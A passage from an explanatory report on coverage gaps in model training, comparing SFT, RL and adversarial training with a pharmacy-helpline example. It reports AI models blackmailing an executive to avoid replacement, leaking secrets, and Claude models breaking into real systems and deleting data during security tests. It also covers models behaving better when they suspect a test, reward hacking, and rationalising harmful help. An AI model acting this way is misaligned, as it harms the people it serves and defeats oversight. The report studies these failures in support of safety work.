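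On geometry problems, the teacher ran out of space before reaching an answer 22% of the time. With 900 training problems, on-policy distillation scored 40.2% and SFT scored 48.1%. Most of the gap came from unfinished answers, since students trained with on-policy distillation finished 63% of the test problems and those trained with SFT finished 76%. When Yang and colleagues continued training the SFT students with on-policy distillation, the share of problems they finished fell from 76% to 62%.

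DAgger works only if the expert can act correctly in the situations the learner reaches. In this experiment the teacher often couldn't. It rarely finished solutions that the student had started but failed to finish, even when the prompt included the answer. Filtering protected the SFT student because it removed unfinished solutions, which have no correct final answer, from the training data. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the teacher's feedback caused the failures, since the problems it couldn't finish may simply have been hard for both models.

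For the pharmacy chain, this means checking that a teacher model can fix a muddled order before using it to correct the assistant's muddled orders. If the teacher can't, a smaller set of recordings that all end well may be better.

### Halfway into a bad answer

Training a model on its own output also leaves a coverage gap, because a model that usually behaves well seldom starts a harmful response and so gets little practice at abandoning one halfway through. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* that lasting good behaviour requires a model to recover from a wider range of partly misaligned states than it encounters in this kind of training. They compare the problem with the one that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell described in imitation learning.

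They tested the idea on models that tended to follow misleading hints in exam questions. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 20-billion-parameter model switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one on 6.6% of the questions it could otherwise answer. When some of the training started partway through a bad response, the rate was 2.0%. This is indirect evidence that the missing states mattered, and the advantage was less clear on a smaller model.

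The helpline's demonstrations have the same gap. None of them shows a pharmacist telling a parent to wait and see, then realising the mistake and telling them to call an ambulance.

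## A documented case: safety training on chat, tests with tools and dilemmas

Researchers usually study coverage gaps by creating them deliberately, but Anthropic found one by accident in Claude 4, the family of models it released in 2025. The models' safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, but people were starting to use such models as agents, with access to email and other software. Anthropic has since published the tests that exposed the failure, an explanation of the cause, and its attempts to fix the problem, including one that mostly didn't work.

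### Blackmail at a fictional company

In the 2025 tests, Anthropic had 16 models from several developers oversee email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before anything else) gives the model the main goal of serving American interests. The emails show that the company is adopting a more global strategy, that an executive called Kyle Johnson will replace the model with another system that afternoon, and that Johnson, who is married, is having an affair. The model can send email without anyone's approval.

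Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 15% for the older GPT-4o. In another scenario, a supposed rival company asks for confidential military blueprints, with a guarantee in the emails that nobody will replace the model. All 16 models leaked the blueprints, at rates ranging from 4% to 100% of runs. Anthropic called such behaviour agentic misalignment.

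When the team removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone and only one run ended in a leak, so coming across a secret was not enough by itself to cause blackmail. Adding rules to the system prompt, including one against using personal affairs as leverage, cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Several models recognised in writing that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway.

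The rates are high partly because Anthropic repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave and closed off the honest alternatives. For example, colleagues have already failed to change Johnson's mind, and the chief executive is unreachable. The prompts also mention the affair and the replacement close together, which may have led the models to use one against the other, as a character in a thriller would. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would blackmail someone in an ordinary office, and Anthropic knew of no real case at the time. But the rates do show that safety training had not prepared the models for this kind of input.

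### Why Claude did it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour. Safety training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail. Training for other skills might have had a bad side effect, much as training on insecure code can. Or safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the model fell back on patterns from pretraining. They concluded that this gap in safety training was largely responsible.

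Most of Claude 4's safety data involved no tools, which are software functions a model can call, for example to send an email. This was enough while people mainly used the models for chat. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that in the blackmail scenario, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction about AI often goes. GPT-3 did something similar with the request about the moon landing.

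The chat data was largely for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of RL OpenAI used for InstructGPT, so imitation alone did not cause this gap. A score can correct only the responses a model gives to its training prompts, so RLHF on chat leaves much the same gap as demonstrations of chat. The pharmacy chain would have this problem if it trained its assistant on helpline questions by either method and then gave it the ordering software.

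Kutasov and colleagues have some direct evidence for their diagnosis. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, but the difference suggests that safety training had linked good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

The team also added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to RL tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The user's request stayed the same and the tools were of no use in answering it, but training with these tasks improved behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests faster than training on plain chat. The effect was small, and because the team changed the tools and the system prompts together, we can't tell which mattered more. Still, the result supports the idea that the training prompts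 had been too narrow.

The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that further RL improved behaviour, which would be unexpected if existing training had caused the problem. But they ran this RL on tasks that target harmlessness, so the improvement doesn't rule out a side effect of training on programming or other skills. Nor does fixing a habit with new training show what caused it, because new training can suppress a habit whatever its origin.

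The same behaviour seems to have had a different source at Google. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Gemini that had gone through SFT but not RL. They traced its blackmail in this scenario largely to the model that had written its demonstrations. Having a different model write the responses to one small set of prompts removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did not. They don't know which features of the data transmit the behaviour. Anthropic's diagnosis is plausible for Claude 4, but it may not explain why other companies' models failed the same tests.

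### Ten thousand temptations declined

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious fix of training on scenarios much like the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of honeypots, scenarios that give a model an opening to misbehave. In one, an AI that inspects damaged ships is about to compete with a rival system for all the repair work in the region, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The team kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined such an opportunity and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them.

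Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs before this training and 15% after it, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. This is a surprisingly poor result, since the demonstrations closely resembled the tests and all showed the right decision.

The responses may have been the problem. The AI in the ship scenario refuses to sabotage its rival, but it also dwells on how many safety faults the rival misses and how bad it would be if the rival won. A model that imitates this response practices arguing for cheating as well as refusing to cheat.

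The team then had Claude write the responses with an extra paragraph in the system prompt, and deleted that paragraph before training. The most effective paragraph described an AI that opposes deception and argues openly against rules it considers unjust, but leaves the final decision to humans. Claude's responses now explained its ethical reasons for declining. Training on them cut the misbehaviour rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

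| Data used to fine-tune Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining a temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Declining, with ethical reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kim and Kim's results with refusals that gave only a reason suggest the same thing. A bare decision is consistent with many lessons, and an explanation rules some of them out. But the added paragraph may also have changed the tone of Claude's responses or the options they covered, and the experiment doesn't separate these changes from the effect of the reasons.

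### Advice on someone else's dilemma

In the most efficient dataset, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, without facing any temptation itself. In one example, a power grid's automatic defences need human approval if they might affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, so the grid's security architect asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to pick a number, because that decision should involve the company's operations staff and executives. It asks why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests acting automatically only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

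Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots with ethical reasons. The advice data was all chat, but it improved the model's behaviour in tests where the model acted as an agent.

Training on advice about dilemmas did little good unless Claude rewrote its first drafts of the advice. Claude produced the dataset from sections of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. It wrote a user's message and revised it, then drafted a response and rewrote it to fit the relevant section more closely. When the team skipped the revision of the user's message, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the full process's rate. When the team skipped the rewrite of the response, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

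Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating good behaviour is often insufficient and that a model should learn the reasons for it. But the advice dataset also consists of demonstrations, and the team trained on it with ordinary SFT. Their experiments show that some demonstrations work far better than others, but they don't show that demonstrations are insufficient.

The result also makes it harder to estimate coverage from the similarity of inputs. Ten thousand demonstrations similar to the tests achieved less than a much smaller set that was very different from them. How well training generalizes depends on the responses as well as the inputs. The pharmacy chain might therefore gain more from rewriting its pharmacists' best replies to explain their reasoning than from collecting thousands more short ones.

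### Documents and stories

If Claude was falling back on what it had learned in pretraining, changing that should also help. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about the constitution that resembled ordinary pretraining data, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, as well as fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a pretrained model on these documents and stories, which are not demonstrations, and then on a small amount of general chat data.

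A large collection that emphasized stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Neither figure is comparable with the 22% for Sonnet 4, because that is an average over three tests of a model that had completed its normal training.

One set of about 12,000 stories was designed to show good mental health, with characters who set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations. A narrator described their thoughts as well as their actions. Although the stories didn't target blackmail, adding them to the other documents reduced the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

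A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that recalled it better also blackmailed less, and they take this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of it. But the models had trained on different amounts of material, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

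When the team ran RL on four versions of a small model, the three that had first been trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout.

### Passing the tests

Training directly on honeypots lowered the misbehaviour rate in the tests but not in held-out audits, which are automated checks for a wider range of misconduct in scenarios that the training had not copied. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in these audits.

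Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its commercial models. It trained only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots.

A test scenario is useful because it stands in for the many situations that training missed. It loses this value once developers train on close copies of it. Suppose the pharmacy chain discovers that its assistant mishandles the question about the chewed opioid patch and adds ten demonstrations of the right answer. If the assistant then passes a test on chewed patches, the chain has learned nothing about how the assistant would handle a swallowed battery, and it can no longer use the patch question to detect the wider problem.

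A model may also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal signal linked to recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

There was a hint of this in the original 2025 tests, when Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide whether its situation was real before acting. The model blackmailed Johnson 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test and 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real. A model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but the difference is large enough that a low score on an artificial test is hard to trust.

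### How far to trust the repair

Nearly all of the evidence for the repair comes from one company, Anthropic, which trained the models, designed the tests and ran the audits. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with its small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at larger scales. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Anthropic had also changed its RL tasks and rewards, so we can't attribute the result to the new documents and demonstrations alone. The experiments that changed one dataset or one step at a time are more convincing, especially the drop from 19% to 1% after a single rewrite.

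Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpreting models' internal processes at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement rather than an experimental result, and it is compatible with the success of the advice dataset. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, and the advice was the best of those that differed substantially from the tests, so a developer who writes one new dataset shouldn't expect it to generalise as well.

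### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents on 30 July, and in September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

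Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one belonged to a security company that automatically installs packages to scan them for malware. Through that system, Mythos 5 obtained the company's login details and used them to enter its database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.

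The other two models showed more restraint at some point. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task eight times, but the command didn't work, and the model eventually broke into an unrelated machine.

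Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

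The researchers also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, which made the models too quick to find justifications for continuing.

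In the 2025 blackmail tests, Opus 4 behaved better when it stated that its situation was artificial. Mythos 5 used the same idea to justify causing harm. One possible explanation is that a model is more likely to make the ethical choice when it recognises a test of ethics, but loses its main reason for caution when it treats everyone involved as imaginary.

The length of the task probably made the problem worse. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to attack, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays. Once it had taken three more steps after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Like the self-driving car that kept braking, the model tended to continue what it was already doing.

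Anthropic identifies the configuration error as the immediate cause and believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That error can't explain a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online, because the model had been given internet access on purpose (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Anthropic's September assessment doesn't cover this incident.

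Anthropic found no single root cause in the models' training, but it suspects some contributing factors. It had left a set of RL tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly out of concern that they made the model lazy. Some of these tasks were impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version of the model trained with more such tasks had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

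Another cause it suggests is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly by exploiting flaws in its training tasks. Because many training tasks take place in simulations, models may also have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

These suspected causes all lie in RL or its tasks. Anthropic doesn't attribute the break-ins to missing demonstrations or patterns from pretraining, so the break-ins aren't further examples of the failure it diagnosed in Claude 4. But they show that RL can also leave gaps if developers omit the tasks that would teach a model when to stop. Anthropic's safety tests had a similar gap, because none of its security exercises had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

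## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than demonstrations

Experiments suggest that most of the difference in how well reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning generalise comes from the data each method uses. These experiments followed a view, held by many researchers since early 2025, that supervised fine-tuning makes a model memorise its examples while reinforcement learning teaches it something it can apply to new cases. If that is right, the pharmacy chain could close much of its coverage gap by switching algorithms.

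### What RL trains on

Suppose the chain gives its assistant one customer question and has it write eight replies. A scorer gives each acceptable reply 1 and every other reply 0. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RL method, reply *i* with score *r*_i then gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of the eight replies are acceptable, those two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. If all eight or none are acceptable, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

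RL rewards any reply that passes, not just the one a pharmacist wrote. It also directly lowers the probability of the assistant's own bad replies, which SFT never uses.

RL also has a coverage problem, because it can only reinforce what the model already does sometimes. *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) points out that behaviours a model rarely discovers are unlikely to get a strong learning signal. If the assistant gives the right advice about the chewed opioid patch 1% of the time, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of including that advice, whereas a single demonstration supplies it.

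### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The slogan comes from the title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards.

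For each test, SFT and RL started from the same partly trained model and used the same amount of computation:

| What changed in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (cards as text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (cards as images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (streets as text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words (streets as images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
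| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL raised every score, while SFT lowered every one. But on the four tests with a changed rule, RL gained only 3 to 11 points, so much of the difference between them comes from SFT's losses.

RL also depended on SFT. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT on the card game, every RL run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the scorer couldn't reward. RL also couldn't restore the performance of a model that had gone through too much SFT. The gains from RL were larger when the model got more feedback on each problem, from a checking program that identified what was wrong and let it try again. RL improved the score on new card values by about 0.5 points with one check per problem and by 6 points with ten.

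### Prompts that never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated why SFT failed such tests. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always named the four moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". After ordinary SFT, a Qwen model solved 98% of puzzles with these names, but none when the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4.

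They then showed the model the renamed commands but scored its answers by the old ones, and it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied in training. When they replaced the commands in the training demonstrations with random words that changed from one demonstration to the next, the model solved 89% of the puzzles with numbered commands, compared with 69% for RL. This is strong evidence that the training prompts caused the failure, because the algorithm was still plain SFT and a search program had supplied the correct moves.

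Varied prompts didn't help with harder puzzles, but adding worked reasoning to the demonstrations did. On a larger grid with two boxes, the Qwen model solved 19% after ordinary SFT, 10% after RL, and 40% after SFT with both changes. RL still did better on one test, in which a Llama model had to combine five cards instead of four. The worked reasoning came from another model that Lin and colleagues had trained with RL on the same tasks, so the gains from adding it don't show that SFT could have achieved them without RL.

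The pharmacy chain could easily make the same mistake with its prompts. If every demonstration includes a notice that the shop closes at six, the assistant may learn to say "six" without using the notice, and give the wrong time at a branch that closes at eight. Varying the notice in the demonstrations would fix this, but only if someone at the chain realises that the notice will differ between branches.

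### Recovering what SFT lost

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) had questioned the starting point of the comparison in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, a month before Lin and colleagues' paper. They repeated the card and navigation tasks, among others, and tested the model at many points during SFT. Its performance under changed rules peaked early and then declined, while its performance under the training rules kept improving. RL recovered much of the loss but rarely exceeded the early peak. If the comparison starts late in SFT, RL therefore appears to add abilities that the model had earlier and lost.

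Developers can't easily stop training at the peak, because the usual sign of overfitting is a rising loss on held-out examples, and here that loss kept falling. RL also had limits. In the card game, it helped only when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. This fits the formula for the advantage, which is zero when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, so the model learns nothing from that group.

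The pattern also appeared in a more realistic experiment, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went through SFT and then RL on mathematics and was tested on other subjects. Its average score was 55.3 at its peak, 51.1 at the end of SFT and 54.6 after RL. After RL, the model beat its earlier peak on two tests of broad knowledge, but it scored 52.3 on following instructions, far below its peak of 61.4. The averages fit the claim that RL only restores lost performance well, but the gains on the two knowledge tests make that claim a little too strong.

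### Longer training and stronger models

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some SFT models recover lost performance with longer training, without RL. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on some other tests and got worse on others. After eight epochs, it had overtaken the original model on these tests too. For example, its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44% to 63%, and its score on following instructions rose from 64% to 69%.

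The outcome depended heavily on the data. Training on the same problems with human-written solutions of uneven quality lowered the model's programming score from 38% to 20%. Training on worked reasoning from a simple number game raised its science score to 53%, though the game contains no science, probably because the model learned habits such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. The model's strength also mattered. A 1.7-billion-parameter version gained almost nothing from the same training that helped the largest version most.

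This may partly explain why Jin and colleagues' models, with 3 to 11 billion parameters, didn't recover during SFT, although the two teams also used different data. Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim SFT is generally better, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to how developers set up the reward.

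### Giving SFT as much data as RL

All these comparisons between SFT and RL changed both the training method and the number of answers the model learned from. Hou, Zhang and colleagues separated these two factors in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others on subjects such as science, planning and everyday physics. During RL, the model made eight attempts at each problem. For SFT, the team started with one correct solution per problem, written either by the larger Qwen3-14B or by the RL-trained model.

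In mathematics, SFT with one solution per problem matched RL. The SFT models averaged 50 to 52 and the RL model 51, up from 43 before training. On the other benchmarks SFT trailed, until the team increased its data to match all of RL's attempts:

| Training | Examples | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | 8 attempts per problem | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 15,607 | 34.9 |
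| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 138,264 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's solutions | 138,264 | 43.7 |
| SFT on 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 138,264 | 44.4 |

The increase closed the gap, and the 90/10 mix put SFT 0.6 points ahead. The results support a tie better than a win for SFT, because the lead is about one standard error, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once and tried several mixes. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the best mix scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

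The source of the solutions mattered as much as their number. SFT on 138,264 examples from Qwen3-14B alone still scored seven points below RL. Nine tenths of the winning mix came from a model that had already gone through RL on these problems. SFT could therefore pass on what that model had learned through RL, but the experiment doesn't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

A model may learn more easily from text close to what it would write itself. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) applies this idea by keeping ordinary SFT but altering the demonstrations to resemble the model's own output. Similarity also seems to matter in safety training. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that a safety dataset written by DeepSeek-R1 helped a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 more than it helped an unrelated model.

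The early gap may also be weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems. About 70% of the nine-point difference between RL and SFT on Qwen3-14B's 15,607 solutions comes from two related multiple-choice tests, on which the SFT model scored about 1%. One of them offers ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The SFT model was probably giving its answers in a format that the scoring software couldn't parse. That is still a failure to generalise, but it is more like the Sokoban player's continued use of the old commands than an inability to reason.

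### Why extra solutions helped

Hou and colleagues' explanation is that a larger dataset includes more of the rare methods for solving a problem. They had a language model label the method in each solution, such as factoring or proof by contradiction, and found 138, a few common and many rare. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. A dataset with one solution per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and a dataset with eight per problem covered 132.

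To test whether rare methods mattered, they trained another model on solutions that used only the more common methods. On one multiple-choice test, this model used rare methods 455 times and reached the right answer in 40 of those cases, while the model trained on the full range used them 550 times and reached the right answer in 108. This supports their account, although they relied on a language model for the labels and don't report how much the restriction changed the overall scores.

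Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. When the team repeated a smaller set of solutions to use about as much computation, the model did worse on the other benchmarks. But Ren and colleagues found that eight passes over a small set beat one pass over a set eight times as large, so it isn't settled whether new examples help more than repetition.

In the largest datasets, 71% of the examples ended in a wrong answer, and SFT trained the model to imitate them. Hou and colleagues suggest that most of the steps in these solutions were still sound. One language model rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of the samples it checked, and another did so in 82%. The pharmacy chain shouldn't copy this practice, because a reply that correctly explains how opioids slow breathing is still dangerous if it then tells the parent to wait.

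Hou and colleagues also proved a version of their result for a very simple network. After training, RL gives every correct method about the same probability, while SFT generalises only to methods that are common enough in its data. But their theory assumes that RL optimises the exact expected reward and that the untrained network treats all the correct methods alike. It therefore leaves out RL's main weakness, which is that a real model making eight attempts may never produce the rare method.

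Besides coverage of methods, the difficulty of the training problems may explain why RL generalises better. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) attribute RL's advantage in models that read images to an automatic preference for problems of medium difficulty. GRPO has this preference built in, since problems that the model always or never solves have no effect on training. A result from Hou and colleagues also fits this explanation: when they removed the problems that RL had never solved, SFT did better on the other benchmarks despite having about a third less data. This too is an effect of the data, and a developer could reproduce it by choosing demonstrations of suitable difficulty.

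### Questions without an answer key

A program can check whether a sum equals 24 or a box is on its target, but not whether a reply to a frightened parent is right. To score those replies, the chain would need pharmacists or a reward model trained on their judgements. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that reward models trained on subjective judgements can encourage sycophancy, such as agreeing with a parent who writes that the toddler seems fine.

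The reward model also learns from a finite set of judgements. If none of them concerned a swallowed patch, the reward model has to generalise to that case just as the assistant does, and both may fail on the same question. RL would then make the bad reply more likely. The experiments above provide little evidence about this danger, because their scorers could check the answers even when the problem was unusual.

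The extra data in Hou and colleagues' study also added no new kinds of problem, only more solutions to the same 17,400 problems. The helpline equivalent would be eight replies to each of last year's questions. These might teach the assistant more ways to reason about medicines, but the missing mass of questions would stay at 12%. A question as rare as the one about the chewed patch would probably be missing from 10,000 randomly chosen prompts, whether the chain used them for SFT or RL. Claude 4's safety training relied largely on RL and still left such a gap.

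Even when the right prompt is in the set, RL can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose the assistant tells the parent to wait in one reply out of 1,000. Eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of including that reply, and the chain would need about 3,000 attempts at this one question for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the reply appears alongside seven good ones, its advantage is −2.65, so training strongly reduces its probability.

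Broad generalisation can be harmful. Ren and colleagues' models were trained only on mathematics, and they became better at reasoning but also much more likely to help with harmful requests. After training, 67% of responses to such requests showed signs of the model rationalising its help, for example by calling the request educational, compared with 6% before. Training on the same problems without the long reasoning did much less damage. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep trying until it found a way around an obstacle, and that it treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

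RL on mathematics may undo some of this kind of harm. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from a peak of 74.5 to 70.1 by the end of SFT, then rose to 72.9 after RL. The recovery was modest, and an average score provides almost no evidence of how the model handles rare, dangerous requests.

### What the algorithm adds

Most of RL's reported advantage on new tasks seems to come from what the training data covers. SFT caught up when the prompts varied, when the demonstrations included worked reasoning, or when it had as many solutions as RL and most of them came from an RL-trained model. RL is still a convenient way to get such data, because the model generates many solutions itself and training concentrates on problems it can sometimes solve.

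RL's ability to make the model's own bad replies less likely does come from the algorithm itself, and it matters more for safety than these reasoning tests suggest. SFT can make "call an ambulance" more likely, but it has no record of the assistant's other replies, so it can't single out the one that says to wait. RL can do so if training includes a question like the parent's, the assistant makes the mistake during training, and the scorer recognises it.

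## Methods that target the uncovered inputs

Developers can search for inputs that the model handles badly and train on those, instead of waiting for rare failures to turn up in training. This is called adversarial training. They can also limit the loss on every single example, let the model ask a person when it is unsure, or teach it to reason from written rules. Each of these methods helps with some rare failures, but most of them take experts' time or lead the model to refuse some harmless requests.

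### Searching for failures

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first published in 2016) made an early case for adversarial training. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. A model can't learn to avoid such events from experience, but people can often recognise one in an invented example. A pharmacist, for instance, can see that "wait an hour" is the wrong reply to an invented question about a poisoned toddler. Training on invented questions can therefore start before the assistant has served any customers, and it needn't depend on the mix of questions that arrived last year.

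In the ideal version, the developer runs the model on every possible input. Whenever a judge finds a catastrophic response, the developer adds it to the training data with a score of −1, retrains the model and starts again. Christiano argues that the process ends after a limited number of additions if the model learns competently and some way of behaving avoids catastrophe altogether.

Developers can't search every possible input, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁶ questions of 20 tokens. Practical versions therefore use an adversary, a person or a second model that tries to make the model being trained fail. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the developer deploys the model and hopes that real inputs will be no worse than those the adversary tried. Christiano thought that adversarial training had serious problems and wouldn't be enough on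 its own.

The judge can also miss dangerous behavior. A powerful AI system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the judge to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system being trained. Judging is easier for the helpline, because a pharmacist can tell whether a reply about an opioid patch is dangerous.

### Redwood's story filter

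Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested the idea at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). The task was to continue a story by one sentence without injuring any of the characters. A language model proposed sentences, and a second model, called a classifier, estimated the probability that each one included an injury and rejected those for which it was too high.

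Redwood first trained the classifier on 166,210 story excerpts labelled by contractors, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors searched for more passages the classifier missed, using software that helped them reword their text. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on data that included the new examples.

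The classifier became harder to fool. Contractors using the software took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure in the final version, up from 13 for the original. Without the software, they took 44 minutes, up from 20. On ordinary story continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. This shows no improvement, but two misses are too few to reveal a modest one.

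Most of the reliability came from a strict threshold. Redwood rejected a sentence if the classifier gave it more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This discarded a quarter of the harmless sentences, but raters found the remaining ones about as good as unfiltered text.

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Ziegler wrote that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its aim of building a system with no failures the team could find. After about 40 minutes with the same software, a colleague got the classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly.

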